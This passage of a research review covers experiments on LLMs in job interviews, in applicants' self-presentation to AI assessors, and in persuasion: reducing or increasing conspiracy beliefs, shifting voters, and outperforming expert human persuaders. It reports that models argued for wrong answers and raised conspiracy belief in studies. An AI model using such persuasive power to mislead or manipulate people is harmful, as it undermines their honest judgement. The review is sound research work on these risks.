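Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, ran a far larger field experiment with a recruitment firm that was filling entry-level customer-service jobs in the Philippines. They randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants to be interviewed by a human recruiter, to be interviewed by an AI voice agent or to choose between the two. The AI agent followed the same interview guide as the recruiters, used an LLM to compose its questions and told applicants at the start that it was an AI. Applicants knew that a human recruiter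 would review every interview and decide whether to make an offer.

Applicants assigned to the AI received job offers 9.73 percent of the time, compared with 8.70 percent for those assigned to a human, a relative increase of 12 percent. They were also 17 percent more likely to be hired and still in the job a month later, so recruiters do not seem to have made offers to unsuitable people. This comparison covers 53,660 applications. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) cautions that the results come from one provider, one labour market and one type of job. After the study ended, Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the recruitment firm.

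The AI interviews produced more information relevant to hiring, but not necessarily because applicants were more candid. The AI covered the required topics and opened and closed properly in 42 percent of interviews, compared with 39 percent for the recruiters. In a later version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) describe the AI interviews as more consistent from one applicant to the next while still responsive to each person. Applicants also knew a recruiter would review the interview, so they had little reason to fear judgement less with the AI. In a survey, both groups reported similar levels of stress and comfort, though applicants found the AI less natural to talk to. Among those interviewed by the AI, 3.30 percent reported gender discrimination, compared with 5.98 percent of those interviewed by a human.

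About 5 percent of applicants ended the interview because they were unwilling to talk to the AI, and technical faults affected another 7 percent. When applicants had a choice, however, 78 percent picked the AI. Those who did scored lower on language and analytical tests than those who picked a human, so an employer who let applicants choose and then compared the two groups would underrate the AI interviews.

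Many more people may drop out when the interview is an extra step. In *Better Together* (2025), a company invited all 4,323 applicants for four jobs to an AI interview, and about a quarter (1,108) completed it. The interview took 30 to 40 minutes, and the study had no comparison group invited to a human interview, so the low completion rate may be due more to the length than to the AI.

### Describing oneself to an AI assessor

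When an AI also assesses people's answers, they have a reason to tailor them to what they think will score well. Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025) tested this in *AI assessment changes human behavior*, with 12 studies and 13,342 people. In one study, participants rated how analytically they approached tasks on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 5.42 when the researchers mentioned no assessment, 5.60 when they said a human would assess the answers and 5.85 when they said an AI would, so the increase was more than twice as large for the AI.

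Such a shift could change who gets a job. Participants answered again at least four days later, some under the other type of assessor. With a hypothetical pass mark of 6, 27 percent would have qualified only under AI assessment. Some of their results would probably have changed even with the same type of assessor, because people rarely give identical answers twice.

The effect was smaller when something was at stake. Goergen and colleagues offered 1,789 people the chance to join an exclusive research pool and asked them to rank eight attributes, four analytical and four intuitive, by how well each described them. The ranks of the four analytical attributes could add up to anything from 10, if they were all at the top, to 26, if they were all at the bottom. The median sum was 16 for people who expected an algorithm to assess them and 18 for those who expected a person. The difference is roughly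 0.2 standard deviations, about half the effect in an experiment where people only imagined applying to a college.

The cause seems to be a belief that AI values analysis over intuition. In another experiment, the researchers asked some participants to write down why their expectations of the algorithm might be wrong. These participants ranked the analytical attributes no higher than people who expected a human assessor. When the researchers instead told participants that it was wrong to think an algorithm could not process emotions and intuition, the participants overcorrected and presented themselves as less analytical than people facing a human.

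Employers often tell applicants that an AI makes the first assessment and a human makes the final decision. This wording weakened the effect but did not remove it. The median was 18 for AI assessment alone, 19 for AI assessment followed by a human decision, and 20 for a human alone.

Lucas and colleagues found that people were more open with a computer in medical interviews, where they thought nobody was judging them. Goergen and colleagues found that job applicants tailored their answers to a machine they thought was judging them. The two results are compatible if people respond to the audience they imagine.

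### Collecting data with a chatbot

Researchers who switch from human interviewers to a chatbot partway through a study may mistake the effect of the switch for a change in the participants. In the experiment with the seven-point scale, telling people that an AI rather than a human would assess them raised the average by 0.25 points. An employer who made that switch might wrongly conclude that this year's applicants were more analytical than last year's. Researchers can measure the effect by randomly assigning some participants to a human interviewer during the changeover.

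Researchers should also tell every participant the same thing about who will read and judge the answers, and report what they told them. Participants who are told only "You will be talking to an AI" have to guess whether a human will see the transcript, and their guesses may affect what they admit. Promising that nobody will read the answers might make people more candid, but researchers can promise this only if it is true.

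Comparisons of chatbot and human interviews need to include refusals and technical failures. If researchers analyse only completed chatbot interviews, they leave out the people who dislike talking to machines, and those people may differ from the rest in age, education or trust in institutions. Jabarian and Henkel avoided this by comparing everyone assigned to the AI with everyone assigned to a human, whether or not the interview went well.

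More detailed answers are not necessarily more truthful, so where possible, researchers should check what people tell a chatbot against outside records, such as medical tests or employment data.

The chatbot also tends to echo its users. If it rephrases each question in the participant's own vocabulary, two people may answer different questions. Researchers can fix the wording of the main questions and let the model generate only the follow-ups.

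Software that analyses the answers may also need adjusting. Zhang and Yu trained a model to identify what customers wanted from messages written to human staff. Adding blunter and more polished versions of these messages to the training data improved the model's accuracy on messages to chatbots by 2.9 percent. Rewriting the chatbot messages to resemble those sent to humans reduced accuracy by 1.9 percent, possibly because the rewriting removed useful details. Researchers who tidy up participants' answers before analysing them should keep the originals and check that the results hold for both versions.

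## How far can one conversation change a person's mind, and for how long?

In the main survey experiments, one conversation with a chatbot arguing for a position moved average opinion by roughly 4 to 15 points on a 0-to-100 scale. Some of that change can last for two months, but in the longest follow-up so far, only about a seventh of the change remained after five to ten months.

### Arguing with people who believe conspiracy theories

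A conspiracy theory explains an important event as the secret plot of powerful people. Many psychologists thought that evidence would do little to change believers' minds because such theories meet their psychological needs. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected that earlier attempts had failed because the evidence was too weak and too general. If someone thinks the moon landings were faked because the flag seems to wave, an LLM can answer that specific argument, whereas a general history of the Apollo programme would not.

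Participants named a conspiracy theory they found convincing and explained why. A model condensed the explanation into one statement, and participants rated their confidence that it was true from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned them either to discuss the theory with GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model that argued against it with evidence, or to have a conversation about something unrelated. The discussion had three rounds and took 8.4 minutes on average, according to Neuroscience News. Afterwards, participants rated the statement again.

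Participants' belief in the conspiracy theory they discussed with the chatbot fell by about 20 percent in relative terms, so a person who started at 80 would end at 64. The effects in the two experiments were 0.79 and 1.15 standard deviations, which are large by the usual convention. Participants also became less inclined to believe conspiracy theories that the chatbot had not discussed.

The published figures later needed correcting. According to Phelan, in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the researchers learned of inconsistencies that made some reported values hard to reproduce, then found that their analysis had not screened participants as the paper described. The journal *Science* issued an expression of concern, which alerts readers to a possible problem without withdrawing the paper. The researchers maintain that a reanalysis upholds the findings, according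 to Retraction Watch in *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*.

In September 2026, Costello and colleagues released corrected data. The main analyses now cover 2,044 people instead of the 2,190 first reported, and the reduction is still about 20 percent, but the claim about durability is weaker. In the original abstract, quoted by Nieman Lab, they wrote that the effect "persisted undiminished for at least 2 months". In the abstract published with the corrected data, they wrote only that it remained after two months.

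### The effect in new experiments

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) have since repeated their earlier experiment with new participants. *Just the Facts* reports two experiments with 2,193 American adults who believed a conspiracy theory. GPT-4 argued with participants in the first and GPT-5.2 in the second. The table shows how far belief fell and how many people went from leaning toward believing the theory to leaning against it.

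| Experiment and condition | Average fall in belief (points) | Share who changed sides |
|---|---|---|
| First: full conversation | 10.9 | 16.5% |
| First: conversation without facts or reasoning | 3.8 | 5.7% |
| Second: full conversation | 14.6 | 23.1% |
| Second: one message written for the participant | 11.8 | 16.8% |
| Second: conversation on an unrelated topic | 1.4 | 1.5% |

The conversations usually weakened a belief without reversing it. Average confidence started at 80.5 in both experiments. It fell to 69.6 in the first and 65.9 in the second, so the typical participant still thought the theory was more likely true than false.

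The control group's unrelated conversations matter because the researchers kept only people who rated their theory at 50 or higher. People selected for high scores tend to score a little lower the second time, because some of them scored unusually high by chance the first time. This effect, known as regression to the mean, can account for no more than the 1.4 points by which belief fell in the control group. Subtracting those 1.4 points leaves a persuasive effect of about 13 points.

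The statement that participants rated often included their own evidence for the theory, so someone who accepted that one piece of evidence was wrong might have lowered their rating while believing the theory as firmly as before. To test for this, the researchers had the model leave the specific evidence out of the statement for some participants. Belief still fell by 13.3 points in that group, so concessions about single pieces of evidence do not explain the result.

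The back-and-forth of a conversation was not essential, since a single message addressing the participant's own reasons achieved an estimated 79 percent of the full effect, with a plausible range from 58 to 101 percent. Conversations in which the model had to persuade without evidence or reasoning had a much smaller effect.

The effect was smaller among committed believers, but it persisted. In the first experiment, in the conditions that allowed evidence, belief fell by 8.0 points among people who considered their theory very important to their worldview. In the second experiment, among people who said that most or all of those close to them agreed with the theory, the full conversation lowered belief by 7.3 points compared with the control group.

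Related experiments extended the method to politically charged beliefs. For *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 US presidential election. Conversations fact-checking those claims lowered confidence in them more than simply stating that they were wrong. The people most convinced of fraud changed most, though they also had the most room to change. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, reports a similar reduction. Costello, Pennycook and Rand co-authored both studies, so neither is a fully independent replication.

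*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) showed that conversations of the same kind can also increase belief, so a chatbot's ability to change conspiracy beliefs does not depend on arguing for the truth. The researchers measured belief again after the debriefing, the explanation that participants receive at the end of a study.

### Pooling the conspiracy experiments

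The *AI Trials Observatory* (2026), by Ben Tappin, Luke Hewitt and Kobi Hackenburg, provides a broader estimate. It covers randomised trials of how generative AI affects the accuracy of people's beliefs. Across nine trials, conversations with AI reduced conspiracy beliefs by an average of 0.45 SD, according to Velez and colleagues.

The Observatory is a living systematic review. In an ordinary systematic review, researchers decide which kinds of study qualify, search for them, pool the results and publish once. In a living review, they keep searching, add new studies that qualify and recalculate the average. Suppose the existing trials average 0.45 SD with a standard error of 0.08, and a new trial finds 0.20 SD with a standard error of 0.10. The simplest method weights each figure by one divided by its squared standard error:

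weights: 1 / 0.08² ≈ 156 and 1 / 0.10² = 100

new average = (156 × 0.45 + 100 × 0.20) / 256 ≈ 0.35 SD

One new trial could therefore lower the average considerably, so anyone who quotes a living review should say which version they used. The figure of 0.45 comes from version 001, dated November 2026. Frequent updating also raises the risk of a false positive unless the reviewers adjust for the repeated calculations.

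The pooled figure is well below the 0.79 and 1.15 SD of the 2024 experiments. Some of the gap may come from which standard deviation researchers divide by. In the first experiment of *Just the Facts*, everyone started in the upper half of the scale, so the ratings had an SD of only 15.6 points. After the conversation, some people had changed their minds and others had not, and the SD rose to 24.6. The 10.9-point fall in ratings is 0.70 SD when divided by the SD from before the conversation and 0.44 when divided by the one from after. Costello and colleagues divided by the average of the two and reported 0.54. Effects on conspiracy beliefs are therefore easier to compare in points on the original scale than in standard deviations.

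### Voters in three countries

Attitudes toward politicians may be harder to change than belief in a conspiracy theory, because voters hear about the candidates constantly. Hause Lin and colleagues tested this across three national elections in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025). In the American experiment, they randomly assigned more than 2,000 people to talk with a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump.

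*AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris on a 100-point scale after a conversation of about six minutes. In similar experiments during the 2025 Canadian federal election and the 2025 Polish presidential election, the shift was about 10 points. The smaller American effect fits the expectation that opinions are harder to move in a prominent, polarised contest. But the countries also differed in their candidates, parties and participants, so the experiments cannot show why the American effect was smaller.

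Bailey and Torres describe the American shift as roughly four times the average effect of political advertisements tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections, which would put the average advertisement's effect at about 1 point. But the advertisements' effects were measured in earlier experiments with different participants and procedures. If those participants were harder to persuade, the comparison would overstate the chatbot's advantage.

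### Chatbots against campaign advertisements

The comparison is fairer when people from the same sample are randomly assigned to a chatbot or an advertisement. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) did this as part of two experiments with 19,145 participants and seven models, reported in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*.

In the first experiment, in August 2025, some participants talked with a chatbot that argued for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower university fees charged to state residents. Others talked with one that argued against raising the federal minimum wage from $7.25 to $15 an hour. Another group watched a 30- to 60-second video of a person arguing for the lower fees. The control group watched an unrelated video or saw a blank page.

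In the second experiment, in November 2025, the chatbots argued against each participant's existing view. The table shows how many more people per hundred took the chatbot's side than in the control group. Neutral answers count as not taking the chatbot's side.

| Persuader | For lower fees, August | Against a higher wage, August | Both issues and directions, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude (Anthropic) | 22.4 | 15.9 | 18.7 |
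| Gemini (Google) | 20.9 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| GPT (OpenAI) | 19.0 | 11.7 | 15.6 |
| Grok (xAI) | 18.8 | 12.7 | 11.8 |
| Campaign advertisement | 13.5 | 5.9 | not tested |

These figures measure how many people ended up on one side, so they can't be compared directly with the much smaller 3.9 points in the American election, which is an average movement along a scale.

The chatbots' average effect on immigration views was 20.3 percentage points, 1.5 times that of the advertisement. The comparison on the minimum wage is weaker because a technical fault replaced the video with a blank page. Chen and colleagues instead used the result of their own earlier experiment, 9.7 points, and adjusted it to 5.9 to allow for differences between the two groups of participants. The chatbots' average of 13.6 points is 2.3 times the adjusted figure but only 1.4 times the original.

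People also gave the chatbots much more attention than the video. A typical conversation in the first experiment lasted seven turns, in which the chatbot wrote 614 words, while the video lasted at most a minute. The results show that a conversation persuades more than a short advertisement, but not that it persuades more per minute. An advertisement can also reach people who would never choose to discuss immigration with a chatbot.

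Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok models usually the least, but the order in between is uncertain. On the minimum wage in the second experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved 16.7 of every 100 people and Grok 4 moved 10.7, each with a standard error of 1.4. That 6-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance, since its 95% interval is about 2 to 10. GPT-5 was only 2.2 points behind Claude, which chance could easily explain. The ranking also comes from only two issues, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

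All four models in the second experiment moved people more when arguing for a policy, which was the more Democratic position, than when arguing against it. The effects ranged from 16.9 to 26.2 points for arguments in favour and from 7.9 to 11.9 points for arguments against. Because the side a model argued depended on what participants already thought, opponents of the two policies may simply have been easier to move than supporters.

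The experiment on universal basic income by Velez and colleagues had the opposite result. One openly persuasive conversation moved supporters of basic income by 0.42 SD and opponents by only 0.22 SD. Together, the two studies give no reason to think chatbots are generally better at persuading people toward the left.

The choice of participants may matter as much as the choice of model. In a separate survey experiment on basic income, Velez and colleagues recruited people through Prolific and found that one conversation moved opinion by 0.56 SD with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek and by 0.82 SD with Claude Sonnet 5, compared with 0.36 SD among the registered voters in their field experiment. The conversations also differed, so the samples may not explain the whole gap. Still, results from one online panel are a poor guide to how much a conversation would move the general public.

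### What remains weeks or months later

Most of these figures describe opinions a few minutes after the conversation. The table gathers the studies that asked again later.

| Conversation | Effect right afterwards | Effect later | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI presents social media favourably | 0.168 SD | 0.101 SD | 3 weeks |
| AI argues against a conspiracy theory | Belief about 20% lower | Belief still lower | 2 months |
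| AI asks for a charitable donation | 21.3 pp of a £1 bonus | None detectable | About 4.5 months |
| AI argues for a policy | 12.9 pp | 1.9 pp | 5 to 10 months |
| Person argues for a policy | 7.3 pp | 0.4 pp | 5 to 10 months |

In the first of their 2024 experiments, Costello and colleagues asked participants about their beliefs again after about ten days and after two months. About 78 percent of both the treated and control groups completed the first follow-up, so uneven drop-out is unlikely to explain the effect found then.

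Velez and colleagues obtained the social media result in a side experiment before the main part of their field experiment. They paid people to discuss social media with an assistant that presented it either favourably or in a balanced way. About 60 percent of the difference between the two groups remained three weeks later. The three-week estimate is imprecise (95% interval roughly 0.02 to 0.18 SD), so the true share could be much smaller, or the effect might not have faded at all.

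*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* has the longest follow-up. Its participants had discussed British policy issues in writing with an AI or with one of several kinds of human persuader, from members of the public to champion debaters. In September 2026 the researchers asked them to rate their opinions again, and 2,782 people, about two-thirds of the original group, did so. Half of these ratings came at least ten months after the conversation.

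By then, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. The AI's lead had shrunk from 5.6 points right after the conversation to 1.5 points. The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up, but they analysed it with the statistical models preregistered for the original results.

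Over time, the AI kept at least as large a share of its persuasive effect as the human persuaders did. The researchers had some reason to expect the AI's effect to fade faster, because opinions tend to last longer when people have thought an argument through, and the AI's long, rapid messages may have left little time for that.

The lasting conspiracy results and the fading policy results do not necessarily conflict. The conspiracy follow-up ended after two months, so nobody knows whether the change in belief lasted until the tenth month. The topics also differ, since people may seldom hear more about the moon landings but keep hearing arguments about policy in the news and in conversation. The policy study had only one follow-up measurement, so it cannot show whether opinions moved back within days or over months.

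### Politeness or a real change of mind?

Participants in a persuasion study can often guess what the researchers hope to find. Some may say they have changed their minds just to be polite or helpful. Right after a conversation, researchers cannot easily tell such answers from real persuasion.

A follow-up survey makes politeness a less likely explanation. Someone who only wanted to please has little reason to give the same answer ten months later, and may not remember which side the chatbot took. Careless answers cannot explain a lasting effect either, because they would not keep leaning toward the side the chatbot had argued for.

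This reasoning applies only to the part of the effect that lasted. The 11 points that disappeared may have been real changes of mind that wore off, or partly answers people gave to please, and the follow-up cannot show which. Some people may also have remembered their earlier answer and repeated it to seem consistent. The follow-up therefore supports the view that some of the persuasion was real, but not that all 12.9 points were.

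### Why fading matters for real influence

For a campaign, the opinion that counts is the one a voter holds on election day. If the averages from the policy study applied, a campaign that talked with people ten months before a vote would need to reach nearly seven times as many of them (12.9 / 1.9 ≈ 6.8) as one that talked with them just before it to have the same effect on average opinion, and its opponents would have ten months to reply.

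Repeated conversations might keep an opinion from sliding back, and people who use a chatbot every day give it many opportunities to persuade them. But no long-term study has yet tested whether a second or tenth persuasive conversation adds to the effect of the first, only restores what has faded, or does less each time as people tire of the subject. The answer matters more for chatbots than for most other persuaders because another conversation costs very little. How much it matters also depends on how often persuasive conversations occur in ordinary use, where people rarely bring up any particular political issue.

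## Are language models more persuasive than people?

In live text conversations, LLMs from 2025 and 2026 changed opinions more than any group of people researchers compared them with, including champion debaters. Earlier models were about as persuasive as people. The newer models were no more persuasive than the best-prepared debaters when they had to write equally short messages at the same speed.

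In 2019, Harish Natarajan, a former European debating champion, beat IBM's Project Debater, a system built for debating, in a debate on subsidising preschools. Audience support for subsidies, the machine's side, fell from 79 to 62 percent, while support for Natarajan's side rose from 13 to 30 percent, according to *gradual disempowerment from ai in competitive debating*, a 2026 essay by a former competitive debater. The machine's side had little room to gain support because most of the audience already agreed with it. More of the audience still found the machine's content enriching (58 percent, against 20 percent for Natarajan's).

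### No average difference by 2025

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies that compared LLMs directly with people. The studies, found in a search that ended in May 2025, had 17,422 participants and provided 12 comparisons. The average difference was g = 0.02 in favour of the LLMs, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.09. On an opinion scale with a standard deviation of 25 points, that interval would run from about 1 point in favour of people to about 2 points in favour of LLMs.

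The results varied far more than chance would explain, and about 76 percent of the variation reflected real differences among the studies. Of the 12 comparisons, five used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, four used GPT-4 and three used Claude. Participants read a single message in seven and had a conversation in five. Half of the comparisons concerned politics, and most of the rest concerned health. Some studies compared the model with a live human opponent, but the largest, an earlier experiment by Chen and colleagues, compared it with a campaign advertisement. Two comparisons measured only how effective a message seemed, not persuasion directly.

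Hölbling and colleagues tested whether the model, the format or the topic explained the variation, and none did so significantly alone. Together they accounted for 82 percent of it. In this combined analysis, LLMs performed better relative to people in conversations than in single messages, and better on health than on politics. But the analysis also ranked GPT-3 above its successor GPT-4, which is hard to believe. It fitted six numbers to the 12 comparisons, which cover only seven combinations of model, format and topic. No study tested GPT-3 in a conversation or Claude in a single message, so the effects of model and format are hard to separate. Hölbling and colleagues warn that an analysis of so few studies may reflect their peculiarities rather than a general pattern.

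Many of the human persuaders in this early research were also amateurs. Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, instead used messages by professional political consultants. They showed 4,955 Americans written arguments on vaccine mandates, deportations and whether US elections are rigged. GPT-4's messages moved opinion further than the consultants' did, by about 3.0 points when arguing for a statement and 2.4 points when arguing against one. But GPT-4 was ahead only on positions associated with the political right, such as opposition to vaccine mandates, where it led by 6.3 points. If the consultants wrote less convincingly for that side, that alone could explain the result.

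Meta's Llama 3.1 405B did about as well as experienced debaters in *This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026). It faced 20 of them in 100 written debates of six turns each. Independent raters picked the model as the winner 51.2 percent of the time, and it ranked sixth of the 21 debaters. They scored it higher than the humans for clarity, confidence and formality, but no higher for convincingness, evidence or originality. The raters were judging a debate between two other parties, which is different from being argued with directly.

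### Debates and quizzes against live opponents

For *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people hold short written debates on American social and political issues, such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each person debated either another participant or GPT-4. The researchers assigned sides at random and allowed four minutes for opening arguments, three for rebuttals and three for conclusions. In half of the debates, the opponent was also told the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

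The table compares each kind of opponent with a human who had no personal facts. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not.

| Opponent | Change in the odds of agreeing more with the opponent (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal facts | +81.2% (+26.0% to +160.7%) |
| GPT-4 without personal facts | +21.9% (−16.2% to +77.3%) |
| Human with personal facts | −15.7% (−42.2% to +23.0%) |

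An 81.2 percent increase multiplies the odds by 1.812, which can be converted to a probability:

1.812 / (1 + 1.812) ≈ 0.644

When GPT-4 with personal facts and an ordinary human opponent differed in persuasiveness, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4 percent of the time. The results in the other two rows are compatible with no difference from an ordinary human opponent.

The original paper also stated that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive with the personal facts than without them. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) withdrew that claim because of a calculation error. The corrected difference in odds is 48.7 percent, with an interval from −2.9 to 127.6 percent. GPT-4 with personal facts was more persuasive than ordinary human opponents, but the experiment cannot show that the facts were the reason.

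The design may have made GPT-4 less persuasive, because Salvi and colleagues told it to write only one or two sentences at each stage, and its human opponents wrote more. But the humans had no financial reason to try hard.

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) compared language models with people who had a financial incentive to persuade. In the main experiment, 888 people took a quiz of ten questions with two possible answers each, and earned money for correct answers. Some worked alone, and the others chatted about each question with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human persuader. The human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they were arguing for. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or the wrong answer. They told quiz takers only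 that their partner might be a person or an AI and might or might not be helpful.

| Persuader argued for | Quiz takers who followed Claude | Quiz takers who followed a human | Claude's lead (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 88.6% | 85.1% | 3.5 pp (0.8 to 6.1) |
| The wrong answer | 45.7% | 35.4% | 10.3 pp (5.9 to 14.8) |
| Either | 67.5% | 59.9% | 7.6 pp (4.7 to 10.6) |

Claude's lead was larger when it argued for wrong answers, but this does not prove that it was especially good at deception. People who took the quiz alone got about 70 percent of the answers right, so a persuader arguing for the truth had less room to make a difference. Most quiz takers also resisted when Claude argued for a wrong answer.

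Claude's advantage shrank during the quiz. It started about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders and lost about one point per question, which would leave a lead of about 4 points by the tenth question. Quiz takers seem to have learned to distrust it. If Claude had argued for a wrong answer while they stayed confident of the right one, they followed its later advice 60.5 percent of the time, compared with 72.6 percent otherwise. The same experience with a human persuader barely changed how often they followed that person's later advice. The decline may not carry over to political arguments, where there is often no agreed answer to show that the persuader is wrong.

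The result also depended on the model. In a second experiment, quiz takers followed DeepSeek v3 in 62.6 percent of cases, compared with 59.3 percent for humans on the same types of question, but the difference was not statistically significant. This comparison is weaker because the human figure came from the first experiment, so the researchers had not randomly assigned people to DeepSeek or a human.

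The human persuaders were paid, but they averaged only 14 words per question, compared with Claude's 70. To find out whether an LLM can beat people at their best, researchers needed more skilled and better-prepared opponents.

### Champions, canvassers and cash prizes

In *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (2026), later retitled *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues recruited such opponents. The researchers were from the University of Oxford, the UK government's AI Security Institute and other institutions. Participants rated their opinions again five to ten months after the experiment, when most of the effect had faded.

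The first three experiments concerned attitudes to ten British policy issues. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a position on one issue. A website then matched them at random with an AI or with a human persuader who was online at the time, without telling them which. Each written conversation ran for up to ten turns and typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about something unrelated to politics. The AI persuaders were six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, instructed to persuade by providing information.

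The table shows what the researchers offered each of four groups and how far it moved that group's opinion compared with the control group. The AI moved opinion by about 12.9 points.

| Human persuaders | Pay | Preparation | Effect | AI's lead (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | £12 an hour, £10 for the top tenth | None | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp (6.7 to 9.7) |
| 87 tournament winners | £24 an hour, about £8 per conversation, prizes up to £1,000 | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp (4.1 to 7.1) |
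| 19 professional canvassers | £140 an hour, prizes up to £1,000 | Issues known a week ahead | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp (4.3 to 7.5) |
| 56 elite debaters | £30 an hour, about £8.50 per conversation, prizes up to £1,000 | Eight hours of paid research, choice of issues | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp (3.1 to 6.1) |

The tournament winners were roughly the top tenth of 1,154 ordinary people who competed in four elimination rounds over three weeks. They were about 2.5 points more persuasive than the random laypeople. Talent, practice and better pay could all have contributed, and the experiment does not separate their effects.

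The debaters had all reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They voted on which positions they could argue most persuasively, and every other group had to argue the same ones. They and the tournament winners also earned a bonus for each conversation:

bonus = £15 × (persuader's effect / AI's effect)

Someone 60 percent as persuasive as the AI would therefore earn £9, and someone who matched it would earn £15.

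The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm, and the typical one had held about 10,000 conversations in their career. They received the highest hourly pay but did no better than the tournament winners. They had no paid research time and no bonus per conversation. Canvassers also ordinarily talk to people instead of typing, so they may be much more persuasive on a doorstep than they were in text chat.

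Group averages could hide a few people who were more persuasive than the AI, so Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each persuader's effect separately in the first two experiments. The highest estimate was 9.9 points, below the AI's average of 13.9. The debaters held only about 18 conversations each in the first experiment, so the statistical model pulled extreme results toward the group average. Without that adjustment, three of 318 estimates were significantly above the AI's, but about 16 would be expected by chance if every persuader had equalled the AI. The data therefore give no sign that anyone could beat the AI in this setting, although there were too few conversations per person to measure anyone's effect precisely.

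The AI led on all ten issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Its lead was 8.7 points among people who started out fairly opposed to the position and 3.7 among those who already leaned toward it. People who already agree have less room to move, which probably explains part of that gap.

### Coaching the debaters

People can sometimes learn from a machine that beats them, as board game players have. Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether this is true of persuasion by inviting the debaters back. 43 of the 56 returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool.

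The tool let the debaters chat with the AI and read the instructions it had received. It also showed them their earlier conversations and how much each had changed the other person's views. At any point in a conversation, they could see what the AI would have written in their place. They then argued about the same issues again, for the same prizes and bonus.

The debaters learned to imitate the AI to some extent. Their messages became 19 percent longer, and they made 54 percent more factual claims per conversation. But they became only 1.0 point more persuasive, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5, so the improvement could be due to chance. The experiment also had no group of debaters who returned without coaching, so even a real gain might have come from practice alone.

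Coached debaters moved opinion by 9.7 points compared with the control group, more than any other human group. The AI was still 4.1 points ahead of them, and 6.0 points ahead of the uncoached debaters. Both figures compare the debaters with the AI's results in the same experiment. The table's 4.6-point figure compares the debaters with the AI's average across all three experiments.

The tool could show debaters what to write but didn't make them write faster. Before coaching, their messages averaged 54 words and took 95 seconds, or about 34 words a minute including reading and thinking. After coaching, they averaged 59 words and took 110 seconds, or about 32 words a minute. The AI sent 294 words in less than a second. At the debaters' pace, including as much material as the AI would have kept the other person waiting about nine minutes per message.

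### Slowing the AI down

The second experiment tested whether the AI's lead came from writing more and faster than people. Some participants talked with an AI that waited about 92 seconds before each reply and wrote messages about as long as a debater's.

Delaying a reply is simple, but LLMs follow instructions about length only loosely. The researchers therefore adjusted each model's target every day, so that its average over the whole experiment would match the debaters' average:

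today's target = (debaters' average − p × model's average so far) / (1 − p)

Here p is the share of the planned conversations already completed. Suppose the debaters averaged 51 words and a model has averaged 57 words halfway through (p = 0.5). Its new target is (51 − 0.5 × 57) / 0.5 = 45 words, to make up for the earlier excess. The slowed AI ended up averaging 55 words per message.

The restricted AI's lead over the coached debaters was 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6. It was 4.2 points less persuasive than the unrestricted AI in the same experiment, so the limits removed nearly a third of the AI's effect. This result is strong evidence that the AI's advantage over experts depended on how much it could write in the time. The researchers restricted length and speed together, so the experiment does not show which mattered more. Hackenburg and colleagues point to the number of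 factual claims as what the additional words contributed.

The slowed AI still moved opinion by roughly 9.7 points, about twice the 4.7 points that random laypeople achieved at their own pace. The figures come from different experiments, so the comparison is approximate, but it suggests that only unusually skilled and well-prepared people can match these models when the models are slowed to human speed.

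Because length matters, it is also harder to say why the answer changed over the years. Salvi and colleagues limited GPT-4 to a sentence or two at a time, and Claude wrote about 70 words per question in the quiz. The AI in the contest with the debaters wrote about 300 words per message. LLMs improved between these experiments, but researchers also let them write more, and both changes would have increased their lead.

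### Is the slowed AI a fair opponent?

The fair comparison depends on what one wants to know. For a campaign choosing between a chatbot and paid staff to answer voters' messages, the unrestricted result is the relevant one, because in practice the chatbot would not pause for a minute and a half or keep to 55 words. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, describes the tie as the result of adding help for the humans and handicaps for the AI until the two sides matched.

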